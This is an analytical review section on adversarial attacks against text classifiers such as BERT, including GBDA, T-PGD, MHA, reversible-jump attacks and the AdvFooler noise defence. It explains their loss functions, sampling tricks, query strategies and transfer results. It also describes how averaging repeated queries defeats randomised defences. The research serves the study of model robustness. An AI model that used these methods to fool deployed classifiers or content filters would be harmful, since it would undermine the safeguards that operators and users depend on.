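Overconfidence makes a fixed threshold easier to pass. Suppose a two-label classifier gives a wrong label 75% probability, or odds of three to one. Doubling all its logits would leave every predicted label unchanged but square the odds to nine to one, so the same text would now get 90% probability for the wrong label and pass the 0.9 threshold. If the toy model's slope of 0.8 applied to the original logits, the text's chance of fooling a target would still be about 65%, well below the 90% one might expect from the threshold.

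Yin and colleagues' results show that a confidence of 0.9 can be low compared with a model's usual confidence. On AG News, the low-confidence detector caught 82% of TextFooler's far-boundary examples while flagging at most 10% of ordinary articles. Every far-boundary example had a confidence of at least 0.9, so the detector's cut-off must have been higher than 0.9, and BERT's confidence must have exceeded that cut-off on about nine in ten ordinary articles.

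Training can also lower a classifier's confidence without making it less accurate. Yang and colleagues used label smoothing, which changes the probabilities that a classifier learns to reproduce. In ordinary training, the target probability is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest. Label smoothing replaces these with

$$y_k^{\text{smooth}} = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

where $y_k$ is the original target for label $k$, $K$ is the number of labels and $\alpha$ is the amount of smoothing. Yang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.45. With two labels, the correct one then has a target of 0.775, so the classifier incurs a penalty during training for being more confident than that.

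The table shows how smoothing affected BERT when TextFooler attacked it.

| Dataset | Accuracy on ordinary texts | Attack success rate | Average confidence in mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.0% → 92.1% | 96.4% → 88.9% | 78.4% → 63.6% |
| Yelp | 97.7% → 97.7% | 99.3% → 92.9% | 64.9% → 55.4% |
| AG News | 94.8% → 94.7% | 88.3% → 77.5% | 59.0% → 42.5% |
| SNLI | 89.6% → 89.2% | 96.5% → 96.2% | 68.3% → 52.6% |

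On SNLI, smoothing left accuracy and TextFooler's success rate almost unchanged, but lowered the average confidence in mistakes by about 16 points. Requiring 0.7 confidence in the wrong label would therefore probably have rejected many more examples from the smoothed model. A threshold of 0.9 on a smoothed two-label model might reject nearly everything, since the training target is only 0.775 even for the correct label.

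A fair comparison between source models would therefore set the threshold relative to each model's confidence on ordinary texts. Yin and colleagues did this roughly by matching the averages, but the far-boundary examples still stood out on AG News. A stricter version would accept a mistake only if the model's confidence in it exceeded its median confidence on ordinary texts with the same predicted label. This would cancel out a simple rescaling of the logits, such as the doubling in the example above, but it would not correct for overfitting to the source model, because a search can find words that raise one model's confidence however well calibrated that model is.

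## GBDA and T-PGD: optimising a margin with gradients

GBDA and T-PGD use gradients to push the source model further towards a wrong label at each step of the search. The finished text only has to flip a label, whereas Yin and colleagues' acceptance test also has a confidence requirement. GBDA and T-PGD both have impressive results against models whose gradients they never used, but most of those results come from sending the same target model many different texts until one works.

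### Why gradients do not apply directly to words

A classifier such as BERT first converts each token (a word or a piece of a word) into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The gradient shows how the model's scores would change if those numbers changed very slightly. An attacker working on images can follow the gradient directly, because a slightly darker pixel is still valid. Text can't be adjusted this way, because moving the embedding of "good" a little towards that of "fine" gives a point that corresponds to no token.

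One workaround, used in HotFlip, is to estimate the effect of replacing one token with another from the gradient. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, argue that the distance between the two tokens can be too large for this estimate to hold, since a gradient only describes what happens near a point. (They are a different group from Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, who compared 63 classifiers.) Their attack, T-PGD, moves the embeddings in small steps and translates the result back into words. GBDA instead makes the choice of words continuous.

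### How GBDA learns a distribution of texts

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced GBDA, short for gradient-based distributional attack. GBDA learns how probable each token in the vocabulary should be at each position, then draws texts from those probabilities, rather than searching for one altered text.

For a text of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of size $V$, the attack stores these preferences in an $n \times V$ matrix $\Theta$. Applying softmax to row $i$ gives the token probabilities $\pi_i$ for that position. In each row, every entry starts at zero except the one for the original token, which starts at 12 or 15. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a starting value of 15 gives the original token about 98% of the probability.

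To improve $\Theta$ with gradients, the attack needs a smooth path from $\Theta$ to the source model's scores, and drawing a token breaks that path. GBDA therefore replaces the draw with Gumbel-softmax sampling:

$$(\tilde\pi_i)_j = \frac{\exp\left((\Theta_{i,j} + g_{i,j})/T\right)}{\sum_{v=1}^{V} \exp\left((\Theta_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/T\right)}$$

Each $g_{i,j}$ is a random number from the Gumbel distribution. If the attack simply picked the token with the largest $\Theta_{i,j} + g_{i,j}$, it would be drawing tokens with exactly the probabilities $\pi_i$. The softmax turns this all-or-nothing choice into a set of weights, and the temperature $T$ controls how close the weights come to all or nothing. The source model then receives a blend at each position, the weighted average of the token embeddings:

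$$\mathbf{e}(\tilde\pi_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{V} (\tilde\pi_i)_j \, \mathbf{e}(j)$$

The attack scores each blended text with a margin loss, whose parameter $\kappa$ comes from Carlini and Wagner's attack on images:

$$\ell = \max\left(z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k + \kappa,\; 0\right) = \max(\kappa - m,\; 0)$$

As in that attack, the loss stops pushing the logit margin $m$ up once it reaches $\kappa$. Guo and colleagues chose $\kappa$ from 3, 5 and 10. With two labels, a margin of 3 means 95% confidence in the wrong label and a margin of 5 means 99.3%, so even the lowest setting requires more confidence than the 0.9 that Yin and colleagues set.

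Two further terms keep the text readable and close to the original:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\right] + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\, \mathrm{NLL}(\tilde\pi) + \lambda_{\text{sim}} \left(1 - R(x, \tilde\pi)\right)$$

NLL, the negative log-likelihood, is high when a language model finds the sequence of tokens improbable. For an ordinary text $z$ it is

$$\mathrm{NLL}(z) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(z_i \mid z_1 \cdots z_{i-1})$$

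$R$ is BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. A language model assigns each token a vector that depends on its context, and BERTScore matches each original token with the most similar token in the altered text:

$$R(x, z) = \sum_{i} w_i \max_{j} \mathbf{u}_i^{\top} \mathbf{v}_j$$

where $\mathbf{u}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_j$ are the vectors for the original and altered texts, and the weights $w_i$ favour rare tokens. The attack takes 100 gradient steps, averaging over ten sets of random numbers at each.

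The fluency term visibly affects the altered text. In a news story about Turkey's talks with the European Commission, GBDA changed "European Commission" to "eurozone Union" and the second "Turkey" to "Barcelona", and the model labelled the story "Business" with 100% confidence. Without the fluency term, the attack produced "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations", and the model's confidence was 77%.

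### A two-word example

Suppose the whole review is "Superb acting" and each position has one alternative, "solid" for "superb" and "performance" for "acting". Partway through the search, the first row of $\Theta$ holds 0.4 for "superb" and 0 for "solid", and the second holds 0.85 for "acting" and 0 for "performance". Softmax then gives "superb" a probability of 60% and "acting" a probability of 70%. These numbers and the margins below are invented.

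| Text | Probability of drawing it | Source margin | Loss, κ = 3 | Loss, κ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superb acting | 42% | −3.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Superb performance | 18% | −1.8 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Solid acting | 28% | 0.4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Solid performance | 12% | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0 |

Suppose the random numbers in one step are 0.2 for "superb", 1.3 for "solid", 0.5 for "acting" and 0.1 for "performance". The sums are 0.6 and 1.3 in the first position, and 1.35 and 0.1 in the second. A real draw would give "Solid acting". With a temperature of 1, Gumbel-softmax instead gives a blend of 33% "superb" and 67% "solid" in the first position, and 78% "acting" and 22% "performance" in the second. If the model's margin changes in proportion to these weights, it is about −0.46 for the blend, and the loss with $\kappa = 3$ is 3.46. The gradient then raises the entries for "solid" and "performance".

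In the table, both texts that flip the label have zero loss when $\kappa = 0$, so the margin loss does not distinguish between them. When $\kappa = 3$, "Solid performance" has the lower loss, and the search keeps shifting probability towards it.

### The required margin is not an acceptance test

After the search, GBDA draws real texts from the learned probabilities and accepts the first one that the source model mislabels. In the example, it would accept "Solid acting" with a margin of 0.4, although the target margin in the loss was 3. In Facebook's *whitebox_attack.py*, the code released with the attack, $\kappa$ appears only in the loss. The search always runs for a fixed number of steps, and the attack then succeeds if any of up to 100 drawn texts flips the label. So $\kappa$ affects the search steps but not which text counts as a success.

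The finished text can fall short of $\kappa$ for other reasons too. The search measures margins on blends, and a real text may have a smaller one. The search also has to balance the margin against fluency and similarity, so it can settle where a larger margin would reduce similarity too much. Guo and colleagues' preprint gives an example from MNLI's sentence pairs in which changing "camel" to "animal" flipped the label with only 51% confidence. Unless the model gave nearly all the remaining probability to the third label, the margin was far below 3.

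Later attacks require different margins. *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) sets the margin to zero, so that once the label has flipped, the search can concentrate on making the text fluent. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to enforcing a margin. Its attack swaps pieces of words to imitate typing errors, and uses a $\kappa$ of 7 for sentence classification. It adds the loss on the blend to the loss on the text made of the most probable tokens, and if the total is too high, it tries again with more words. The printed algorithm seems to reverse the inequality, but the total is probably meant to fall below $\kappa$. If the two margins were equal, each would have to exceed 3.5. However, the attack finishes by sampling a new text, which only has to flip the label.

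### A transfer test with a thousand tries

To test transfer, Guo and colleagues took 1,000 test texts for each task and learned the probabilities on GPT-2, a language model they had fine-tuned as a classifier. They then drew up to 1,000 altered versions of each text and sent them to the target one by one, stopping when it mislabelled one.

| Target and dataset | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Average queries to the target |
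|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 95.1% | 8.8% | 107 |
| BERT, Yelp | 97.3% | 2.6% | 43 |
| BERT, IMDB | 93.0% | 8.5% | 116 |
| ALBERT, AG News | 94.7% | 7.5% | 84 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 94.7% | 10.7% | 130 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 95.2% | 17.4% | 205 |
| XLNet, IMDB | 93.8% | 12.1% | 149 |

TextFooler's transferred examples left the targets far more accurate on IMDB than GBDA's did, but each TextFooler example was a fixed text that the target classified once. GBDA's test uses the target's answers to choose the example, so the acceptance test runs on the target, and a successful text need not fool GPT-2.

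A thousand tries inflate the success rate far more than the sixteen considered earlier. If each draw had a 0.3% chance of fooling the target, at least one of the thousand would succeed 95% of the time. Here the draws for any one text are independent, because GBDA doesn't adjust $\Theta$ between them. The chance per draw may still be high for some texts and zero for others.

The average query counts give some idea of how many draws the attack needed. BERT still classified 8.8% of the AG News articles correctly after the attack, which must have used all 1,000 draws on each of those. If the average of 107 queries includes them, they account for 88 of it, and the other articles needed about 21 each on average. The same reasoning fits every row of the table. But we can't tell from these averages how often a single draw works, because an average of 21 could mean that most articles took one or two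 draws and a few took hundreds.

GBDA is still a good way to attack a system that allows about a hundred queries per text. It needs only labels from the target, whereas TextFooler used BERT's probabilities and an average of 357 queries on AG News, and still left accuracy higher, at 12.6%. But these results don't show that 91% of GBDA's examples transfer.

Some of the successful texts may also have changed too much. On AG News, the average similarity score was 0.90 for texts that fooled GPT-2 but 0.69 for texts that fooled BERT. GBDA has no similarity limit when it draws texts, so a long series of draws may select the most heavily altered ones. The gap may also reflect different values of $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ in the two experiments. In one MNLI success, the attack changed "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value", which may well change the correct answer. Guo and colleagues asked people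 which of two texts had been altered (people chose correctly 76% of the time), but not whether the original label still applied.

Another experiment examined how much transfer depends on shared training data. When GPT-2 was trained on IMDB instead of Yelp, BERT's accuracy on Yelp after the attack was 26.1% instead of 2.6%. When GPT-2 was trained on Yelp instead of IMDB, BERT's accuracy on IMDB rose only from 8.5% to 11.1%. Many texts therefore still have an altered version that fools a model trained on different reviews, but finding it can take more draws. On Yelp, about ten times as many texts were still classified correctly in all 1,000 draws.

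### How T-PGD perturbs embeddings and reads them back as words

T-PGD adapts projected gradient descent, a standard attack on images. It reads two models while it builds an example: a fine-tuned BERT that supplies gradients, and the model under attack, which supplies only labels. Both are therefore source models in the main experiments. The attack works as follows:

1. It hides one randomly chosen word behind a mask and converts the text to embeddings.
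2. It adds a small random perturbation $\delta$ to the embeddings and runs them part of the way through the BERT that supplies gradients.
3. It converts the resulting internal vectors back into words, using the part of BERT that originally learned to fill in masked words.
4. If the text is new and more similar to the original than any earlier candidate, it sends the text to the model under attack.
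5. It accepts the text if the label flips, the similarity is above a threshold, and none of the new words is an antonym of the word it replaces.
6. Otherwise it takes a gradient step and repeats from the perturbed embeddings:

$$\delta_i = \mathrm{Proj}\left(\delta_{i-1} + \alpha \frac{g}{\|g\|}\right)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size, and Proj resets the perturbation if it has grown too large. A single step is often too small to change any word. The attack continues from the perturbed embeddings rather than from the words it last decoded, so small steps add up until a different word appears.

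T-PGD's loss is $L_1 + \beta L_2$. $L_1$ is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for a classifier, which T-PGD tries to increase. With two labels, $L_1$ equals $\log(1 + e^m)$, so increasing it means increasing the margin $m$. Unlike GBDA's loss, $L_1$ has no threshold $\kappa$ beyond which increasing the margin stops improving the loss. $L_2$ measures how badly BERT reconstructs the original text, and a negative $\beta$ discourages the search from increasing it.

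### What T-PGD's ablations measure

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of removing parts of the attack on SST-2's film-review sentences. The gradients always came from BERT.

| Model under attack | Full T-PGD | Random noise instead of gradients | No reconstruction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 97.0% | 47.5% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 94.8% | 56.6% | 100% |
| ALBERT | 93.6% | 51.4% | 100% |
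| XLNet | 97.3% | 49.9% | 99.4% |

Random noise alone succeeded on about half the texts, which shows how much an attack can achieve by generating variations and testing each on the target model. Using gradients raised the success rate by 38 to 47 percentage points on RoBERTa, ALBERT and XLNet, which is decent evidence that the directions that mislead BERT also tend to mislead other models. Dropping the reconstruction term raised the success rate slightly but reduced average similarity from 0.92 to 0.79 on BERT. Removing random masking lowered the success rate against BERT from 97.0% to 92.2%.

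The attack also worked when the BERT model supplying gradients was trained on other reviews, succeeding on 93.3% of texts with IMDB reviews and 96.4% with Amazon reviews. For these figures, as for those in the table, the attack used the target model's labels, so none of them measures how often fixed texts transfer.

The number of tries may also explain GBDA's low success rate in this study, 57.2% against BERT on SST-2. Hou and colleagues measured 85.7% for GBDA against a BERT on the same dataset. In Yuan, Zhang and colleagues' test on XLNet, GBDA failed on 43% of texts and used 103 queries on average. If it used its full allowance on every failure, the allowance was at most about 240 draws, far fewer than the 1,000 in GBDA's own transfer test.

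### One fixed text: BERT to RoBERTa

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues did run one test of fixed texts, in which they built examples against BERT from 1,000 SST-2 sentences and measured how many fooled RoBERTa. The table also shows the share of words that each attack changed in a separate test on XLNet.

| Attack | Fooled RoBERTa | Words changed (XLNet) |
|---|---|---|
| T-PGD | 45.3% | 14.8% |
| PSO | 44.7% | 16.0% |
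| PWWS | 28.2% | 20.2% |
| TextFooler | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| BERT-Attack | 11.0% | 23.8% |

T-PGD's 45.3% is far below the 94.8% it reached when it could query RoBERTa. It leads PSO, the particle swarm attack, by 0.6 points in a single run, which is well within chance. The lead could even depend on the denominator, because Yuan, Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether the rates are shares of all 1,000 sentences or only of those that fooled BERT. If they are shares of all 1,000, dividing by each attack's success rate on BERT puts PSO ahead, at about 52% against 47%.

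PSO transfers well without gradients, so good transfer doesn't require them. All five attacks accept a text when the label flips, yet their transfer rates range from 11% to 45%. The attacks that changed the fewest words transferred best, which is more evidence against the idea that heavier changes make examples transfer.

Changes in meaning don't explain the ranking either. Human judges gave the original label to 92% of unaltered sentences, 68% of T-PGD's examples and 48% of BERT-Attack's. If examples transferred mainly because their correct label had changed, BERT-Attack's should have transferred much more often than T-PGD's. Still, given T-PGD's 24-point drop, changed meanings could account for up to about half of its 45% transfer rate.

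### Margin, randomness or extra tries

The margin in GBDA's loss, the randomness of its sampling and the extra draws tried on the target could each explain its success against other models. Only the extra draws are tested separately. Guo and colleagues plot accuracy on AG News against the number of draws, from one to a thousand, for three targets. The learned probabilities stay the same along each curve, so the fall in accuracy comes only from the additional draws. In the same plots, a smaller $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$, which allows larger changes to the text, reduces the number of draws needed.

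No experiment isolates the margin's effect on transfer. Guo and colleagues tuned $\kappa$ on held-out data but don't report transfer for each value, and T-PGD has no comparable setting to vary.

Randomness could help transfer, because GBDA's loss averages over many random blends, and a substitution that only works in one exact combination of words will score badly. This might reduce overfitting to the source model, which attacks that choose their steps at random are also meant to do. But Guo and colleagues report no run without the noise. The help text in Facebook's code lists a setting that would take the most probable token at each position, which would be a natural comparison, but when the user selects it, the loop that should build the text never runs. In an ablation of T-PGD, random masking raised success by 4.8 points. However, this is success against a model the attack can query, and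 a wider search could produce the same gain without making any single text more transferable.

GBDA would suit a cleaner test, since $\kappa$ is a single adjustable number. An experimenter could learn the probabilities for the same articles with $\kappa$ at 0 and again at 5, take the first text from each run that fools the source model, and send it to the target once. Any difference would come from $\kappa$, but the larger value would probably also change more words, so the experimenter would have to compare texts with similar numbers of changes. Sending the most probable text instead of a random draw would show whether sampling helps when the target receives only one text.

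## Random acceptance: sampling attacks, added noise and randomised classifiers

GBDA draws its words at random, but the text it draws then has to pass an ordinary test for a label flip. Randomness can also enter an attack in other places, with quite different consequences for transfer:

- The step rule can be random, so that the attack sometimes keeps a change that makes the source model less wrong. The finished text still has to flip the label.
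- The attacker can add noise to the source model's score before the acceptance test, so that a text may pass once and fail the next time.
- The classifier itself can be random, usually because its owner has added noise as a defence.

A random step rule might reduce overfitting to the source model, and noise in the acceptance test might filter out examples that only narrowly change that model's label. Noise in the classifier mainly makes the attack's search harder.

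### MHA: a random walk through texts

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, based their attack, MHA, on Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a standard method for drawing samples from a complicated probability distribution. The attack wanders from text to text and tends to spend more time on those with a high score, which is

$$\pi(x) \propto \mathrm{LM}(x) \cdot C(\tilde y \mid x)$$

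Here $\mathrm{LM}(x)$ is the probability that a language model gives the text, and $C(\tilde y \mid x)$ is the source model's probability for a wrong label. MHA moves through the text from left to right, proposing to replace, insert or delete a word. It makes the proposed change with probability

$$\alpha(x' \mid x) = \min\left\{1, \; \frac{\pi(x')\, g(x \mid x')}{\pi(x)\, g(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

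where $g(x' \mid x)$ is the chance of proposing $x'$ from $x$, and $g(x \mid x')$ is the chance of proposing the reverse. Without this correction, the walk would visit some texts too often simply because many proposals lead to them.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the current text is "The film is very touching" and MHA proposes deleting "very". The shorter sentence is 1.5 times as probable under the language model, but the deletion lowers the wrong label's probability from 0.30 to 0.16, so the ratio of the scores is 1.5 × 0.16 / 0.30 = 0.8. Suppose also that MHA proposes insertions and deletions equally often, and that an insertion at that position would choose "very" 25% of the time. Then $\alpha$ is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, so MHA accepts the deletion one time in five even though it makes the wrong label less probable, whereas TextFooler would never keep such a change.

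To replace a word, the black-box version of MHA, which uses no gradients, draws the new word from 30 candidates in proportion to the score of the resulting text. The two ratios in the formula then cancel, so MHA always accepts the change if the old word is also among the candidates. If it isn't, the reverse proposal has zero probability and MHA rejects the change. In the experiments, this version accepted 17.9% of its proposals on IMDB and 9.7% on SNLI.

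MHA stops its random sampling as soon as the label changes and returns that text. On IMDB, the black-box version fooled a BiLSTM on 98.7% of reviews, the same rate as the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues, with a similar number of queries (1,372 vs. 1,428). On SNLI, it succeeded on 86.6% of sentence pairs, compared with 76.8% for the genetic attack.

Zhang and colleagues did not measure transfer, and MHA's examples on SNLI would have been a poor test of it, because the attack doesn't require a new word to mean the same as the old one. In one example, the premise is that a man is holding a microphone in front of his mouth. MHA changed the hypothesis from "a male has a device near his mouth" to "a man has a device near his car", and the model's answer changed from "follows" to "neither follows nor contradicts". The new answer is right, so a transfer test would count a target model as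 fooled for answering correctly.

### Reversible jumps and restored words

Ni, Sun and Liu (2024) use the same kind of random walk in their reversible jump attack (RJA), but with a different score:

$$\pi(x') \propto \left(1 - p_y(x')\right) \cdot \mathrm{Sim}(x, x')$$

At each step, RJA randomly either changes one more word or restores a changed one. If it changes a word, it draws the substitute from words found in both a language model's predictions and a synonym dictionary. It then uses the Metropolis-Hastings rule to accept or reject the result.

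Unlike MHA, RJA continues after the label flips. Ni and colleagues let it run for up to 1,000 steps, after which it returns the text most similar to the original among those that fooled the source model. The score rises with the model's confidence in the wrong label, but the final choice doesn't depend on how confident the mistake is. With two labels, a text with a wrong-label probability of 0.90 and a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.72, while a text with 0.55 and 0.95 scores 0.52. The walk favours the first text, but if it visits both, RJA returns the second.

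An additional procedure, Metropolis-Hastings modification reduction (MMR), tries to restore original words. It keeps each substitute with probability

$$\frac{e^{I_w}}{1 + e^{I_w}}$$

where $I_w$ is how far the correct label's logit falls when the attack deletes the original word $w$. MMR therefore proposes restoring a word that has no effect half the time, but a word with an effect of 2 only 12% of the time. It applies the Metropolis-Hastings rule to the result, then redraws the substitutes for the words that are still changed. HQA-Attack never accepts a restoration that undoes the flip. MMR sometimes can, although the text it finally returns must fool the source model.

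Ni and colleagues tested transfer by exchanging adversarial examples between a BERT-based classifier and a model they call TextCNN, though they describe it as having an LSTM layer. They used the Emotion dataset of short texts, each labelled with one of six emotions. RJA with restoration transferred best of the attacks they compared, with a success rate above 80%. RJA without restoration still beat most of the other attacks. The exact rates appear only in a chart.

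Restoration left fewer words changed, so this is another case where smaller changes did not prevent good transfer. The result doesn't show that restoring words helps, because MMR also redraws the remaining substitutes and gives the search more steps.

The transfer rate may also be high because flips on Emotion are often wide. In the published example, RJA with restoration replaced "wonderful" with "lovely" in "made a wonderful new friend", which cut the correct label's probability to 0.8%. The other five labels share the remaining 99.2%, so at least one of them has 19.8% or more. The logit margin is therefore at least

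$$\log \frac{0.198}{0.008} \approx 3.2$$

That exceeds the margin of 2.2 that a two-label attack needs for 90% confidence, even though RJA has no confidence requirement. A single example is weak evidence about the average, but TextFooler's successful version of the same sentence also reduced the correct label's probability to only 5.0%. If such margins are common on Emotion, a confidence threshold would reject few examples, so the acceptance test could explain little of the difference between attacks.

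### Fraud's Bargain Attack: a score that stops rewarding confidence

In an earlier attack by the same team, the step rule gives confident mistakes no such advantage. Ni, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Fraud's Bargain Attack*, use the score

$$\pi(x') \propto 1 - \max\left(p_y(x'), \tfrac{1}{K}\right) + \lambda\, \mathrm{Sim}(x, x')$$

where $K$ is the number of labels and $\lambda$ sets the weight of similarity. Once the correct label's probability falls to $1/K$, lowering it further adds nothing, and only greater similarity can raise the score. With two labels, this happens exactly at the flip. With six, the label might flip while the correct one still has a probability of 0.40, and the search can then gain by pushing it down to 0.17. When the search ends, the attack returns the text with the fewest changes among those that flipped the label.

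The attack's random proposals are 60% substitutions, 20% insertions and 20% deletions. Ni and colleagues compared the attack with a version that doesn't use the Metropolis-Hastings rule to select among these proposals. Selection raised the success rate against the BERT-based classifiers from 21.4% to 81.9% on AG News, from 52.4% to 99.3% on SST-2 and from 79.1% to 100% on IMDB. Part of the reason may be that a walk without selection could easily break the limits on a successful text, which had to have a similarity above 0.5 and fewer than 25% of its words changed.

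These results show that selecting changes is better than not selecting them, but not that random selection is better than strict selection. Testing that would require comparing it with a version that keeps only improvements, which would also show whether the random step rule affects transfer.

The attack transferred better than its rivals between the BERT-based classifier and TextCNN on Emotion, although the rates again appear only in a chart. Comparing how well RJA and Fraud's Bargain Attack transfer would be informative, because RJA continues to reward confidence after the flip and Fraud's Bargain Attack largely doesn't. However, neither paper includes the other attack, and the two differ in too many ways for a comparison across papers to isolate the effect of the score.

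### Adding noise to the margin

MHA, RJA and Fraud's Bargain Attack take random steps but end with a fixed test for success. An attacker could make this test noisy by adding a random number $\varepsilon$ to the source model's logit margin $m$ and accepting the text if $m + \varepsilon$ is positive. If $\varepsilon$ is standard normal, a text passes one test with probability $\Phi(m)$ and $k$ independent tests with probability $\Phi(m)^k$.

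The table compares having to pass one test with having to pass five out of five. The last column uses the toy model from the discussion of TextFooler, with its invented slope of 0.8.

| Margin without noise | Passes one test | Passes five of five | Chance of fooling the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.00 | 16% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 0.04 | 52% | 4% | 32% |
| 0.85 | 80% | 33% | 57% |
| 2.20 | 99% | 93% | 90% |

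Five tests act as a soft threshold on the margin, rejecting nearly all narrow flips and accepting nearly all wide ones. The chance of acceptance reaches 50% at a margin of about 1.13, which is a confidence of 76% when there are two labels.

Suppose half of an attack's candidates have a margin of 0.04 and half have a margin of 2.2. An ordinary flip test accepts them all, and 61% fool the target. Requiring five passes under noise accepts 48% of them, and 87% of those fool the target. But a margin threshold of 1.13 would accept 50%, and 90% of those would fool the target. Noise has no advantage over a threshold here if the attacker can read the source model's scores.

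A different design has the opposite effect. Suppose an attack tries 50 candidates, each with a margin of −1, and accepts the first that passes a single noisy test. The source model still classifies all 50 correctly, but the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - \left(1 - \Phi(-1)\right)^{50} \approx 99.98\%$$

The attack almost always accepts a text that hasn't flipped the label, because any of 50 candidates can pass by chance. The highest of 50 standard normal numbers averages about 2.25, so the highest-scoring candidate typically appears to have a margin of about 1.25. In the toy model, that candidate has only a 10% chance of fooling the target.

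Requiring five passes doesn't fully solve the problem. If 50 candidates each have a margin of 0.04, at least one will pass all five tests 84% of the time. An attacker could avoid this by choosing one candidate by its noiseless score and running the noisy tests only on that candidate.

The effect also depends on the scale of the source model's logits. Doubling the logits would halve the noise relative to the margin, so a text that only narrowly flips the label would pass the attack's success test more often.

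A limited search found no experiment on text that adds noise to the source model's score before the acceptance test and then measures transfer. Such an experiment should include a comparison with a threshold without noise that accepts the same share of texts. Otherwise, better transfer might be attributed to the noise when it was caused by a stricter test.

### How a randomised classifier misleads an attack

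Defenders have studied noise more thoroughly. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvFooler, which adds normally distributed noise to a classifier's hidden layers every time it processes a text. The classifier needs no retraining. Its owner makes the noise as strong as possible without lowering accuracy on ordinary texts by more than a chosen amount, such as one percentage point.

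The noise mainly disrupts the attack's ranking of words. TextFooler and BERT-Attack rank each word by how far the correct label's score falls without it, and AdvFooler adds noise to both scores in that comparison. If $\nu$ is the variance of the noise and is small, the measured importance is approximately normal, with the true importance as its mean and a variance of

$$\nu \left( \|\nabla g_y(h(x))\|^2 + \|\nabla g_y(h(\tilde x))\|^2 \right)$$

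Here $\tilde x$ is the text without the word, $h$ is the part of the network before the noise, and the gradients show how sensitive the correct label's score $g_y$ is to changes in the hidden layer. (The paper prints the gradient lengths without the squares, but the variance requires them.)

A little noise can change how an attack ranks words by importance. Suppose deleting one word truly lowers the score by 0.3 and deleting another lowers it by 0.2. If the noise in each query has a standard deviation of 0.1, the attack will rank the two words in the wrong order 24% of the time. In one news article that Hoang and colleagues show, the word ranked most important changed from "Airlines" to "Yesterday".

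The table shows how accurately BERT classified texts after an attack, and how many queries the attack made on average.

| Dataset and attack | Accuracy, ordinary BERT | Accuracy, AdvFooler | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, TextFooler | 36.8% | 50.1% | 317 → 701 |
| AG News, BERT-Attack | 46.5% | 53.4% | 338 → 753 |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 11.9% | 49.1% | 439 → 2,759 |
| IMDB, BERT-Attack | 8.9% | 40.7% | 367 → 2,645 |

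The defence helped much more on IMDB, possibly because a single word usually matters less in a long review, so the same noise would more easily hide the differences between words. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell only slightly on IMDB, from 92.1% to 91.9%. On AG News it fell from 95.1% to 93.7%, a drop of 1.4 points, although the paper lists 0.53.

AdvFooler can also make an attack accept a text that isn't adversarial. A hard-label attack that moves from a heavily changed text back towards the original will pass through texts close to the decision boundary. If the classifier happens to mislabel one of these texts, the attack can accept it even though the classifier would usually label it correctly.

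To remove these false successes, Hoang and colleagues ran the classifier five times on each supposed example and took the most common label. Under a hard-label attack, ordinary BERT's accuracy was 58.3%, compared with 78.8%, 83.3% and 85.7% with AdvFooler at three increasing strengths. The vote matters because, with two labels and standard normal noise, a text with a margin of −1 has a 16% chance of fooling the classifier in a single run but only a 3% chance of doing so in at least three of five runs.

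### Whether repeated queries restore the attack

An attacker can reduce the noise by submitting the same text several times and averaging the scores. In the two-word example, averaging ten queries for each deletion would reduce the chance of ranking the words wrongly from 24% to about 1.3%. But the extra queries count towards any limit on the number of queries the attack can make.

Hoang and colleagues tested averaging with TextFooler on AG News. Within the attack's original query limit, averaging made the attack less effective, and the defended BERT's accuracy after the attack rose from 50.1% to 70.2%. With ten times as many queries, accuracy fell to 41.0%. Ordinary BERT's accuracy was 36.8%, so averaging with the extra queries removed about two-thirds of the protection.

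Averaging achieved less on IMDB, where TextFooler with the larger limit still left BERT 41.2% accurate, compared with 11.9% without the defence. In the paper's comparison, averaging appears not to have helped the attack at all, because the accuracy listed for TextFooler without averaging is 40.7%. That is probably the BERT-Attack figure, since the main results give 49.1% for TextFooler. If 49.1% is correct, averaging removed about a fifth of the protection.

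Repeated queries can therefore restore much of an attack's success, at least on short texts, but a real system might notice or block them. An attacker who builds examples on a separate source model doesn't query the target during the search, so the target's noise can't mislead the search. Success then depends on whether the finished text still fools the target when the target's internal values vary.

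### Finished examples on a noisy target

Hoang and colleagues came close to measuring this in one experiment. They used HotFlip to build examples on BERT without noise, then ran them through the same BERT with AdvFooler's noise added, again taking the most common label from five runs. HotFlip succeeded on 60.0% of AG News articles against ordinary BERT and 48.5% against the noisy version. On IMDB, the rates were 35.8% and 16.6%.

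If the figures cover the same texts, about 81% of the successes on AG News survived the noise, but only 46% of those on IMDB did, even though the noise barely affected ordinary IMDB reviews. This suggests that many of the successful attacks on IMDB only just crossed the decision boundary, which fits the idea that one substitution tends to overshoot the boundary less in a long text. The evidence is indirect, because Hoang and colleagues don't report the margins and they chose the noise separately for each dataset. A noisy copy of the source model is also much more similar to the source than a separately trained target would be.

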